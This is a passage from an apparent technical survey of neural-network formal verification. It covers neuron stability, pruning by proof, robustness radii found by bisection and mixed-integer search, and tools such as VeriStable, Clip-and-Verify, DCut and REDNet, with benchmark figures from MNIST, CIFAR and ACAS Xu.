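Without the penalty, the algorithm removed no neurons from any classifier, whatever its width or depth. This result may not be comparable with the 32 to 42 per cent of neurons that were sample-stable, because those averages appear to pool networks trained at every strength of the penalty. Networks trained without it may have had far fewer sample-stable neurons.

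The number of removable neurons can also differ from the number of stable ones. The algorithm deletes every neuron that is always off, but it merges an always-on neuron into others only if its weights are a linear combination of the weights of other always-on neurons in the same layer. Some stable neurons can therefore remain. The algorithm can also remove neurons that aren't stable. If an entire layer is always off, the network's output is constant, and the algorithm discards all the hidden layers, including neurons that switch. The penalties used on the classifiers never made a whole layer stable, so the number of neurons removed from these networks is a lower bound on the number that are stable.

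Serra and colleagues do not report how many sample-stable neurons they proved stable at each strength, but their appendix allows a rough estimate. On average across the settings listed there, the algorithm removed about 10 per cent of the neurons for MNIST, 29 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 30 per cent for CIFAR-100. If the sample-stable averages come from the same settings, at least about a third of the sample-stable neurons in the MNIST networks were stable over the whole pixel box, and at least 70 per cent in the CIFAR networks. Up to two thirds of the MNIST neurons that never switched on training images may therefore switch somewhere in the box, although only about 1 per cent switched on new handwritten digits.

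### Why the penalty matters

The pixel box is an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the uniform mid-grey image. A first-layer neuron is therefore stable over the box only if the absolute value of its pre-activation at mid-grey is at least half the sum of its absolute weights. With 784 weights of size 0.05, this threshold is 19.6. If the penalty reduces all but ten of these weights to zero, the threshold falls to 0.25. Kumar and colleagues also attribute the rise in stable neurons in their MNIST networks to sparser weights. They saw this rise with both ℓ1 regularisation and adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it.

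The share of connections removed indicates that these neurons were in the first hidden layer. In the CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers, a penalty of 0.00005 made 12.9 per cent of the 500 neurons removable, an average of 64.5, along with 15.7 per cent of the connections. These percentages evidently exclude the connections from the pixels, which leaves 41,000 in the network. A first-layer neuron accounts for 100 of these and a neuron in one of the middle layers for 200, so 64.5 first-layer neurons would account for 6,450 connections, or 15.7 per cent. The same arithmetic fits the networks with two, three and four hidden layers, which lost between 62 and 67 neurons each.

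At that penalty strength, the removable neurons were in the first layer, where stability is easy to prove. The result therefore provides little evidence about deeper neurons, which need the mixed-integer search. With stronger penalties, removing first-layer neurons alone cannot explain the connection counts, so some deeper neurons must also have become removable.

With a penalty of 0.0002, the algorithm removed around 90 per cent of the neurons from most of the MNIST autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. In three or four of the five networks for each architecture, every hidden neuron was stable, so up to the output layer these networks were a single affine function over the entire pixel box. Proving this kind of stability takes little computation because the networks have little nonlinearity left, but their reconstruction error roughly doubled.

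### Excluding the brightest and darkest images

Serra and colleagues also tried a region smaller than the full pixel box. They restricted the sum of all 784 pixel values, which could otherwise range from 0 to 784, to between 15 and 320, the lowest and highest totals they had observed. They preferred this to limits on individual pixels because rotating or shifting a digit changes which pixels are bright but not the total brightness.

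The results cover only running time, not whether more neurons became stable. Among the cases that finished within the time limit under both versions, verification was faster with the smaller region in 69.6 per cent, and the geometric mean running time fell by 17.7 per cent.

The restriction still allows many of the unusual inputs that produce a neuron's extreme values, although it excludes nearly all of the box by volume. If every pixel is uniformly random, the total averages 392 with a standard deviation of about 8, so 320 is about nine standard deviations below the average. Suppose half of a neuron's 784 weights are 0.05 and the other half are −0.05. In the full box, an image with white pixels at all 392 negative weights lowers the pre-activation by 19.6. An image with a total of at most 320 can still lower it by 16. A region that follows the data more closely would have to restrict which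 pixels are bright together, as well as how many.

### Dead neurons in collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which makes sampling much more informative. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019), Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues looked for "dead" neurons, which output zero for every input. They ran random inputs through each of the 45 networks to find candidates, then checked them with a verifier called Marabou. They could remove 11 to 15 of the 300 hidden neurons in most networks, and 29 in one.

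The proof has a small gap because Marabou cannot check whether a neuron's output differs from zero, only whether it can reach a chosen positive number ε. If Marabou finds that the output cannot reach ε, the neuron might still switch on with an output below ε. This hardly matters for compression if ε is tiny, but the result does not strictly prove that the neuron is stable.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, also searched for neurons that are always on. Over the full input domain, 4 per cent of the neurons were always off, and including the always-on neurons raised the total to only 4.2 per cent, or about 13 per network.

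They also counted neurons that are almost stable. If a pre-activation ranges from l to u on either side of zero, the best single line through the ReLU misses it by at most −lu/(2(u − l)), half the relaxation error discussed earlier. Allowing an error of up to 0.01 per neuron raised the removable share only from 4.2 to 4.9 per cent. Most of the other neurons therefore have pre-activations that go well past zero in both directions within the operating range.

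### The same networks in small boxes

Lahav and Katz then cut the range of each input into eight equal slices, which gives 8^5 = 32,768 boxes, and looked for neurons that never switch within a box. They used three steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Compute bounds on each pre-activation with a mixed-integer solver, allowing ten seconds per bound, and set aside every neuron whose bounds prove it stable.
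2. Run 100,000 random inputs from the box through the network and discard every remaining neuron that switches.
3. Give Marabou up to four hours per query to prove that the neurons still left are stable.

The first step proved an average of 67.3 per cent of the neurons stable across all the boxes. In the 50 randomly chosen boxes used for the complete procedure, the bounds proved 68.5 per cent stable and the random inputs showed another 26.4 per cent to be unstable. That left 5.1 per cent, or about 15 neurons per box, for Marabou. It proved about five of these stable, or 1.7 per cent of all neurons, which brought the stable total to 70.2 per cent. Over the full domain, only 4.2 per cent of the same networks' neurons were stable.

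The other 3.4 per cent, about ten neurons per box, consist of neurons that Marabou showed to be unstable and neurons on which it ran out of time. Lahav and Katz do not give the number in each group. They report that 7.2 per cent of the neurons remained undecided at the end, but this figure also covers the separate question of whether deleting a neuron that switches would ever change the network's advisory.

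At least 95 per cent of the neurons that never switched in 100,000 random inputs were stable throughout the box. Of all neurons, including those that the bounds had already fixed, 73.6 per cent were sample-stable and 70.2 per cent were provably stable. Only a third of the neurons that reached Marabou were provably stable, but these were the hard cases that the bounds had not settled.

In some boxes, Lahav and Katz could remove every neuron, leaving a purely linear network, but in another they could remove only 58 per cent. These figures include neurons that switch without affecting the advisory. Fifty boxes are enough for a reasonable average but may miss unusual parts of the operating range.

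### Deploying the pruned network

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) combines sampling and proof to verify fairness in 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. The networks predict outcomes such as a person's income or credit risk from a table of attributes. Fairness here means that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, get the same prediction.

Their tool also divides the inputs into boxes, for instance people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. In each box it removes the neurons that it can prove inactive, using interval arithmetic and then a separate solver query for each neuron. The average share of neurons removed ranged from 11 to 96 per cent across the networks.

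If the verifier still cannot decide the property within 100 seconds, the tool runs 1,000 random inputs through the network and lists the neurons that never activate. It deletes only those whose values are also unusually small compared with those of the neurons that activated. In 22 of the 25 networks, this removed at most another 5 per cent of the neurons. These figures don't measure how often sampling was wrong, because the tool leaves many of the listed neurons in place and does not check the ones it deletes.

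Biswas and Rajan propose deploying the pruned network instead of the original, which removes the need to prove that the deleted neurons were stable. The two networks may differ on a rare input that would have activated a deleted neuron, but the verification proof is about the pruned network and remains valid. Pruning caused no loss of accuracy in their tests. This approach only helps someone who can replace the network. A regulator verifying a network already in service would still need a proof that the deleted neurons were stable.

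### Training images compared with random points

The high success rate in the ACAS Xu boxes probably doesn't carry over to images. A hundred thousand points would fill a grid with ten values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs, but a grid with only two values per pixel of an MNIST image would need 2^784 points. Even in a small ball, random sampling can fail to find a switch almost every time, as it would for the earlier neuron with 784 weights.

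The results also depend on where the samples come from. Lahav and Katz drew random points from the same box they wanted a proof for. Serra and colleagues sampled training images, which occupy a tiny part of the pixel box, and then tested the neurons over the whole box. Some of the gap between the two results therefore comes from the mismatch between the sample and the region, and some from the number of inputs. Neither study varied one while holding the other fixed.

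The networks are also small by current standards. The largest network ISA handled had 1,600 hidden neurons. Serra and colleagues used only sampling for LeNet, the one convolutional network.

Neither study tested whether neurons that never switched state on the training data are stable over a small L-infinity ball around an image. A neuron that is stable over the whole pixel box is also stable in any ball inside it, so the proportions that Serra and colleagues removed using ISA are minimums for the proportion stable in such a ball. If a neuron switches somewhere in the pixel box, ISA's search does not determine whether it is stable in a particular ball, because the input that switches it may lie outside that ball.

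## Measuring how large a region can be verified

Researchers usually choose the radius ε of an L-infinity ball beforehand, such as 0.1 for MNIST. They can instead look for an image's robustness radius, the largest ε at which the predicted class never changes within the ball. This radius, which many papers call the critical ε, differs from image to image, and finding it usually takes several verification runs on the same network.

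### Searching by bisection

If a verifier proves that the class stays the same throughout a ball, the proof also covers every smaller ball around the same image. A counterexample in one ball also lies in every larger ball around that image. We can therefore find the radius by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half in which the answer changes.

Suppose an image's robustness radius lies between 0 and 0.4. The verifier finds a misclassified image in the ball of radius 0.2, so the robustness radius is at most 0.2. It then proves the property at 0.1, so the radius is at least 0.1. At 0.15 it runs out of time, which leaves both bounds unchanged. A proof at 0.125 or a counterexample at 0.175 would still narrow the interval. If the verifier had decided every query, nine queries would have located the radius to within 0.001.

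*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) describes a version that also uses the position of each counterexample. For example, if the misclassified image found at 0.2 differs from the original by at most 0.17 in every pixel, the upper limit drops to 0.17 immediately.

Timeouts tend to occur close to the radius, where they do the most harm. In a much smaller ball, the correct class scores highest by a wide margin everywhere, so even loose bounds can prove robustness. A much larger ball usually contains many misclassified images, and a verifier can find one quickly. Near the radius, the smallest margin in the ball is almost zero, so a slight relaxation error prevents a proof, and any counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy a tiny part of the ball.

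### Certified radii and successful attacks

The true radius lies between the largest radius that a verifier can certify and the distance to the nearest known counterexample. The first depends on the verifier and how long it runs, and the second depends on how good the search for counterexamples was. The gap between them can be wide.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact radii for 100 MNIST test images on small networks. The best lower bounds from verifiers that use relaxations and never branch averaged less than half the exact radius. The gap was larger for deeper networks.

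Attacks err in the other direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, changes the pixels step by step to increase the network's error while staying inside the ball. Tjeng and colleagues compared it with their exact verifier on four networks of the same design, each trained to resist changes of a different size. At ε = 0.1, PGD found misclassified versions of 4.11 per cent of the test images, while the verifier showed that 4.38 per cent had one. At ε = 0.4, PGD found them for 39.22 per cent and the verifier for 48.98 per cent, so PGD missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. It was most likely to miss those whose radius was close to ε.

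*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used bisection on ten MNIST images to measure the gap between the certified radius and the distance at which a PGD attack succeeded. That distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with a relaxation to limit the worst-case error.

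The same gap appears in transformers, the networks behind language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so a verifier has to relax these products as well as the ReLUs. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tighten the relaxation of the products and look for the largest change to a sentence's words that they can certify.

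### Minimising the distance directly

Tjeng and colleagues can also find the radius without bisection, by asking a solver for the nearest misclassified image. With x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, the problem is to minimise t subject to these conditions:

- −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every pixel i
- 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i
- the network assigns x′ to a wrong class

Mixed-integer constraints much like those of ISA encode the network, with a binary variable for each neuron that may switch. Measuring the distance adds only linear constraints. If the solver finishes, the smallest t is the exact robustness radius and x′ is a nearest counterexample. On this task, the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier.

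Treating the radius as an unknown makes neurons harder to prove stable. The verifier's bounds on each neuron then have to hold wherever x′ might be, which at the start is the whole pixel box, rather than only over a ball of fixed radius.

Tjeng and colleagues verified one MNIST network at ε = 0.1 using two sets of bounds. When they computed the bounds over the perturbation ball, a query took 3.5 seconds and explored about two search nodes on average. When they computed the bounds over the full pixel box and imposed the ball only afterwards, the averages were 58 seconds and 650 nodes. Both versions checked the same property on the same inputs, so the extra work came entirely from the looser bounds, which left more neurons for the solver to split.

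*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports similar trouble when minimising the sum of the pixel changes. Only the smaller MNIST networks were manageable. Running an attack first should help. If it finds a misclassified image at a distance of 0.12, the nearest one cannot be further away, so bounds over the ball of radius 0.12 are sufficient.

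### Sharing work between queries

Bisection runs the verifier on almost the same problem many times, and most tools start from scratch each time. Elsaleh and colleagues modified Marabou to record the branches it has closed. Suppose Marabou proves at ε = 0.2 that no counterexample has neuron A active and neuron B inactive. The ball of radius 0.15 lies inside the larger one, so this combination, which the paper calls a conflict, cannot produce a counterexample there either.

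Conflicts carry over only to smaller balls. In the earlier run, a query at 0.125 could reuse conflicts from the queries at 0.2 and 0.15, but not from the query at 0.1, because the 0.125 ball contains inputs that the 0.1 query did not cover. The query at 0.15 ran out of time, but conflicts from the branches it closed can still be reused.

At each step of the search, a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver compares the current branch with the stored conflicts. If the branch contains a forbidden combination, Marabou drops the branch. If the branch makes A active, the conflict above lets Marabou set B to active without splitting on it. B is not necessarily stable within the branch. It may be inactive for many inputs there, but none of those inputs is a counterexample.

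Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 MNIST test images, using a network with two layers of 256 neurons and a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The number of images whose radius they could determine within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 of the 1,000. Marabou stored an average of 107 conflicts per image but used them only about eight times to close a branch or fix a neuron's state. The stored conflicts may list more neurons than necessary, and shorter conflicts would apply to more branches.

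The speedup was larger, a factor of 1.92, when Marabou split difficult input regions in half. The average time for 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Each half lies inside the region it came from, so it can inherit all of that region's conflicts, whereas bisection sometimes moves to a larger ball.

*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reuses more of the earlier search. It writes each query as a mixed-integer program in which a new ε changes only the limits on the pixels. For each branch, the solver already has a linear formula that turns these limits into a bound on the result, so it can update the bound without solving the branch again. It continues splitting only where the new bound is too weak.

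The experiments used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver, on three MNIST networks and ten test images, with an hour for each query. The search started with a coarse grid of radii, then approached the robustness radius from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query timed out. Of 798 queries, SYMPHONY verified 285, falsified 36 and timed out on 474, with errors on the other three. Timeouts were particularly common where the outcome changes from verified to falsified. This was partly because SYMPHONY runs no attacks and often failed to find counterexamples that probably existed.

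When both the old and the new radius were verifiable, reusing the search cut the average time by 89 to 97 per cent, depending on the network. On one network it fell from 538 to 16 seconds. Starting from a verified radius also solved 170 queries that had previously timed out. But when both radii were falsifiable, the average time rose from 142 to 731 seconds. An old search tree saves a lot of work in a proof, which has to cover every branch. Falsifying the property takes only one counterexample, and the old tree may not lead to it.

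Bosman, Liu and colleagues also saved time by reusing searches between different images and even different networks. In those cases the old bounds may no longer be valid, so a verifier would have to recompute them before relying on the proof. The researchers point out that SYMPHONY is not a state-of-the-art verifier. Faster tools already compute much tighter bounds before they branch, so reusing searches would probably save a smaller share of their time.

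### How the radius varies between images

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured radii for many images. They chose bisection over direct minimisation because it works with any verifier. They used 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training and the first 100 images of both the training set and the test set, excluding those that a network already misclassified. The search covered 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with an hour of processor time per query. If timeouts left a gap, they recorded the largest verified radius below it, so their figures are lower bounds on the critical ε.

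To save time, they ran several queries in parallel. With two at a time, they divided the interval into three parts instead of two. A proof at the larger radius makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary, and a counterexample at the smaller radius makes the query at the larger one unnecessary. Running two queries at a time reduced the average wait per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9. Running eight reduced it to 1.2 hours but used 2.7 times as much processor time as running one.

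Only 61 of the 2,301 searches had an undecided query next to the radius, so most of the measurements are accurate to within 0.002. The average radius on training images ranged from 0.030 to 0.073 across the 12 networks. The common test radius of 0.1 is larger than all of these averages, and for many images the correct answer at 0.1 would be "falsified".

The networks' ranking also depends on the radius. At ε = 0.012, one network kept the correct class for all the training images it had classified correctly, and a second did so for 93 per cent. At ε = 0.04, the first did so for 49 per cent and the second for 66 per cent.

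For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius has a bell-shaped curve. In such a distribution, most images have fairly small radii and a few have much larger ones. The evidence for this exact shape is weak, because the test did reject it when Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurement with 400 images on five networks. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. The log-normal curve may also be only an approximation, and 100 images may have been too few to reveal the difference. Either way, using the curve to predict the smallest radii, which matter most for safety, would be risky.

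They found no statistically significant difference in radius between training and test images for any network. However, the average radius was 3 to 11 per cent smaller on test images for ten networks and equal, to the precision reported, for the other two. Training may have a small effect that about 100 images per network are too few to confirm. But all the networks were evaluated on the same images, so these test images may just be harder.

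An image's radius also depends on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average correlation was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Larger radii after adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues then took the networks with the lowest and highest median radii and retrained them on altered images. One method used FGSM, which alters each image in a single step, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The other used PGD, with changes of up to 0.3. The last column of the table gives the share of test images with at least one undecided query between the largest verified radius and the smallest falsified one.

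| Network | Training | Test accuracy (%) | Average radius, training images | Test images with undecided queries near the radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest median radius | Ordinary | 75.7 | 0.030 | 4.9 |
| | FGSM | 91.0 | 0.188 | 31.5 |
| | PGD | 80.2 | 0.270 | 35.1 |
| Highest median radius | Ordinary | 94.1 | 0.073 | 19.4 |
| | FGSM | 97.8 | 0.244 | 36.0 |
| | PGD | 78.2 | 0.290 | 31.2 |

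After adversarial training, the average radius rose to roughly the size of the perturbations used in training. For the network with the lowest median radius, timeouts became 69 times as common after FGSM training and 59 times as common after PGD training. One likely reason is that the queries that determine the radius now cover balls several times wider, where more neurons tend to switch between active and inactive. Most of the radius distributions on MNIST no longer fitted a log-normal curve.

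For harder datasets, the measurements reflect the verifier's limits as much as the network's robustness. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not decide any query for 30 per cent of the test images after ordinary training, or for 62 per cent after PGD training. On a network for German traffic signs, between 63 and 85 per cent of the images had undecided queries near the radius, depending on the training method. The verifier for these results was α,β-CROWN, which ran on graphics processors with an hour allowed per query. Even on MNIST, every test image had undecided queries near the radius for one adversarially trained convolutional network.

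### Balls that are not centred on data

A ball around a data point can grow only until it reaches the nearest failing input, even if the failing inputs on the other side are much further away. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore moves the centre. Suppose a network with one input gives acceptable outputs only when that input is between 0 and 1, and the data point is at 0.1. The largest ball around that point has a radius of 0.1. If we find the nearest failing input on each side, at 0 and 1, and move the centre halfway between them, the radius becomes 0.5.

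LEVIS-α does this with many inputs. It finds pairs of failing points in different directions, moves the centre to the average of all these points, and repeats until the radius stops changing. The final ball touches the edge of the acceptable region on two nearly opposite sides. The method works best on compact regions, because in a curved region, or one with holes, the average of several edge points can be a failing input.

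Chehade and colleagues tested LEVIS-α on a network with three inputs that approximates power flows in a small electricity grid and must keep its outputs below a limit. The radii LEVIS-α found were three to nine times those from two methods that keep the centre fixed. One of these methods finds the exact largest ball around the data point, and the other uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change.

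A second algorithm, LEVIS-β, covers more of the acceptable region with many balls. It moves outwards from each ball, stops short of the nearest failing input in that direction, and computes the largest ball around the new centre. On the grid network, the balls became smaller towards the edge of the region. On MNIST, most radii were below 0.07, similar to the radii Bosman and colleagues measured around real images. LEVIS-β does not search for the centres that would give the largest balls, so larger balls may exist elsewhere.

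The MNIST results also rely on a faster solver whose guarantee depends on how the neurons behave. It writes each pre-activation as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative and their product is almost zero. At most one of them can then be much above zero, so p is approximately the neuron's output. This replaces most of the binary variables with continuous ones, leaving binary variables only for neurons where p and q are both zero. On an MNIST network with 894 neurons, the average solving time fell from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds.

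A continuous solver can return a failing input that isn't the nearest one. Chehade and colleagues guarantee that the solution is the nearest only as long as the neurons keep the states they have at that solution. If some neurons switch inside the ball, it may contain a nearer failing input with a different activation pattern, which would make the ball unsafe. The error in their tests was small, at most 0.004, but a radius from this solver is only an estimate until an exact verifier has checked the ball.

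### What a radius says about neuron stability

As noted earlier, a robustness radius may be larger or smaller than the distance at which the first neuron switches. It can even change while every switching point stays where it is. Consider a network with one input x, a data point at x = 0 and three neurons with pre-activations x + 1, x − 0.1 and x − 0.2. Let the correct class lead by

b − ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.2),

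where b is a constant in the output layer. With b = 1.6, the lead reaches zero at x = 0.3, so the radius is 0.3 and two of the three neurons switch inside the ball. With b = 1.05, the lead reaches zero at x = 0.05, before any neuron has switched. Changing b moved the radius from 0.3 to 0.05 without affecting when any hidden neuron switches.

Trained networks also have unstable neurons inside balls that a verifier can certify. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues certified balls of radius 0.1 around about 90 per cent of the test images. In balls of that size, they could not prove stability for an average of 55 of the network's 400 neurons.

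Bisection could measure neuron stability directly, since shrinking a ball never makes a stable neuron unstable. It is unnecessary for first-layer neurons, because the switching-radius formula covers them. At nine queries per neuron, the 256 second-layer neurons in the network that Elsaleh and colleagues used would require 2,304 queries per image. Neither they nor Bosman and colleagues made this measurement. Their radii describe only the predicted class, so they don't show whether neurons that never switched state on the training images are stable within the same balls.

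Neuron stability affects the radius a verifier can certify in a given time. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. In one, an average of 121 neurons were not provably stable, and the verifier decided every test image in an average of 3.5 seconds. In the other, an average of 546 neurons were not provably stable, queries took 136 seconds, and 3 per cent of the images remained undecided. Some of those images may have a true radius above 0.1 that the verifier could not certify within its time limit.

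## Experiments that change the input region and keep the network

A neuron that is unstable over a large region may be stable over a smaller one, so researchers can change the number of stable neurons without retraining the network. For example, dividing the ACAS Xu input range into boxes raised the share of neurons that were provably stable from 4 to 70 per cent. Verifiers also shrink regions throughout a run, because every split excludes some inputs. Other experiments compare hundreds of regions around one image.

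To measure the effect of the region alone, an experiment has to keep the network and the bounding method the same. Few of the experiments do this. Most also tighten the bounds, search in parallel or reuse earlier work, so only part of the speedup comes from the smaller regions.

### Neurons that become stable after a split

The neuron z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 from the earlier example is unstable over the unit square. So is a second neuron, w = 0.8 − x₁ − x₂, which runs from −1.2 to 0.8 there. If the verifier splits on z, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5 in the branch where z is inactive, so w is at least 0.3. That makes w stable, and the verifier doesn't need to split it. In the branch where z is active, w runs from −1.2 to 0.3 and is still unstable.

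The verifier benefits from the change only if it recomputes its bounds. Zhou and colleagues point out that leading verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start, because updating them after every split would take too long. Such a verifier would still use the bounds −1.2 and 0.8 for w.

VeriStable, a verifier built by Duong and colleagues, looks for neurons that are stable within the current branch at selected points in its search. It sets up an optimisation problem that describes the network and fixes the state of every neuron already split. It then picks the undecided neurons with a bound close to zero, since a small improvement may make them stable. For a neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 0.7, a solver first tries to raise the lower bound. If the bound reaches zero, the neuron is active throughout the branch. Otherwise, the solver tries to lower the upper bound.

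They tested VeriStable on 38 MNIST networks, using only problems that two leading verifiers had failed to solve within 200 seconds. That left 90 problems, and they excluded the 39 that no verifier could solve. The table shows how many of the other 51 each version solved within 900 seconds. The averages count an unsolved problem as 900 seconds. A restart abandons a slow search and begins again with a different order of splits, but keeps the combinations already ruled out.

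| Version | Problems solved (of 51) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 867 |
| Search for stable neurons | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and search for stable neurons | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Looking for stable neurons helped VeriStable little on its own, but it more than doubled the number of problems solved when the verifier also explored branches in parallel. Duong and colleagues explain that stable neurons narrow the search tree, so a parallel search covers more of it at each step. VeriStable found most of these neurons early in the search, when each one removes the most later work.

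Every version in the table splits the region, so the rise from 14 to 38 shows the benefit of recomputing bounds after a split, not the benefit of smaller regions alone. The problems in the table were also chosen for their difficulty. On five standard competition benchmarks, the full version solved 528 of the 529 problems with a known answer, and the baseline solved 502.

### Cutting away part of the region

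Calling a solver for every neuron is slow. Clip-and-Verify, a method by Zhou and colleagues, computes similar bounds using formulas that run on a graphics processor. In one comparison, it took 0.0028 seconds for a round of bound updates, while a commercial solver stopped after ten steps took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate. The method treats each split as a linear constraint on the input and uses the constraint in two ways.

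Relaxed clipping shrinks the box that contains the region. In the branch where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5, neither input can exceed 0.5, so the unit square becomes a square half as wide. The verifier then recomputes each neuron's bounds over the smaller box. For a neuron with the pre-activation 0.6 − x₁, the range shrinks from between −0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.1 and 0.6, so the neuron is now stable. The lower bound on w rises only to −0.2, because the smaller box still contains the corner (0.5, 0.5), which violates the constraint.

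Complete clipping uses the constraint itself, adding a multiple β of x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 to w. That expression is never positive in this branch, so w is at least as large as the sum. With β = 1, the sum is 0.3 for every input, so w is at least 0.3 and the neuron is stable. For a single constraint, the best β is either zero or a value that makes some input's coefficient zero, so the method can find it by checking a short list of values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

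For deeper neurons, the constraints are approximate. If a neuron must be inactive, any linear lower bound on its pre-activation must be at most zero, which constrains the input. The constrained region may include some inputs that activate the neuron, but it never excludes one that leaves it inactive, so the proof remains valid.

The verifier can also derive constraints on the input from the property. Suppose it has shown that the correct class leads by at least 2x₁ − 1 throughout the unit square. The property then holds wherever x₁ is above 0.5, so the verifier can discard that half and no longer has to consider neurons that switch only there.

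Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of clipping on problems with few inputs, where α,β-CROWN splits input ranges instead of neurons. The lsnc benchmark covers neural controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used inside computer systems. Each cell gives the number of subproblems in millions, then the total time in seconds for the properties verified.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
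|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 (115) | 66.4 (98) | 5.3 (84) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 (281) | 2.6 (150) | 1.5 (169) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 (1,581) | 2.3 (1,166) | 2.1 (2,846) |

Relaxed clipping nearly isolates the effect of the region, because the verifier computes bounds in the same way over a smaller box. It reduced the number of subproblems by 48 to 64 per cent. Complete clipping also improves the bounds. It removed up to 96 per cent of the subproblems but took longer on each one, and its total time on nn4sys was more than double that of relaxed clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so different hardware may explain part of the speedup. With clipping, only one more property was verified across the three benchmarks.

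Clipping made more difference on harder control problems, such as proving that a neural controller brings a simulated quadrotor back to equilibrium from a wide range of starting states. On the standard version of this problem, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the three-day limit without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger range of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

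Shrinking the box is less useful for images. Requiring the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to total at most 392 removes half the volume of the pixel box, but the smallest box around what remains is still the full pixel box, because any single pixel can still take its full range of values. On four image benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues therefore relied on complete clipping. It raised the number of verified properties from 334 to 351 with ordinary branching, and from 347 to 366 when the verifier also learned constraints from closed branches, out of at most 426 that could be verified. These comparisons used the same hardware, but they don't separate the effect of smaller regions from that of better bounds.

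### Splitting the region along a neuron's boundary

When a verifier halves one input range at a time, some neurons never become stable. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which equals the larger of the two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output, but a standard relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The neuron is unstable in any box that the line x₁ = x₂ passes through, because the box contains points on both sides of the line. After ten halvings of x₁ towards 1, the upper bound is still about 1.001, which is too high to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

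A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem. On one side the neuron is inactive and the output is x₁, and on the other it is active and the output is x₂. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts by changing the coordinates of the input so that one new axis is x₂ − x₁. For a deeper neuron, the tool has only linear lower and upper bounds on the pre-activation, so it may need to cut the region into three pieces, one where the neuron is active, one where it is inactive, and one where it may still switch.

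On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older verifier that halves input ranges, in 93.5 per cent of cases, sometimes far fewer. In one case, it proved the property with 64 verified subproblems, compared with ReluVal's 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6 per cent of cases, because it has to solve linear programs to find the limits of each piece.

The cuts explain only part of the drop in subproblems, because DCut also keeps the bounds from earlier steps and uses a newer linear relaxation taken from another verifier. In the two-input example, the first calculation after the cut still gives 1.5. DCut reaches the correct bound by recording that the neuron is now active and repeating the calculation in the original coordinates. A version of ReluVal with the newer relaxation and stored bounds would have been a fairer comparison.

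### Removing stable neurons before the search

A verifier can also use the input region before it makes any splits. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* describes REDNet, a tool that computes bounds over a given ball and builds a smaller network for that ball. REDNet deletes provably inactive neurons. Provably active neurons act linearly, so it merges them into at most as many neurons as the next layer contains. It works backwards from the last hidden layer because the output layer often has only ten neurons.

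The smaller network matches the original for every input in the ball but may differ outside it, whereas the compressed networks of Serra and colleagues match the original over the whole pixel box. REDNet has to build a new network for each ball, but it can remove many more neurons.

Across 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks were on average 10.6 times smaller. The largest classifier shrank from 286,820 neurons to an average of 7,207. Since the reduced network keeps every neuron that is not provably stable, on average at least 97 per cent of the original neurons were provably stable over the ball. A fully connected MNIST network shrank only from 1,536 neurons to 992. The two networks differ in training, data and radius, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the region's effect. The researchers say that smaller perturbations allow more reduction, but they do not report results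 for the same network at several radii, which would have tested this.

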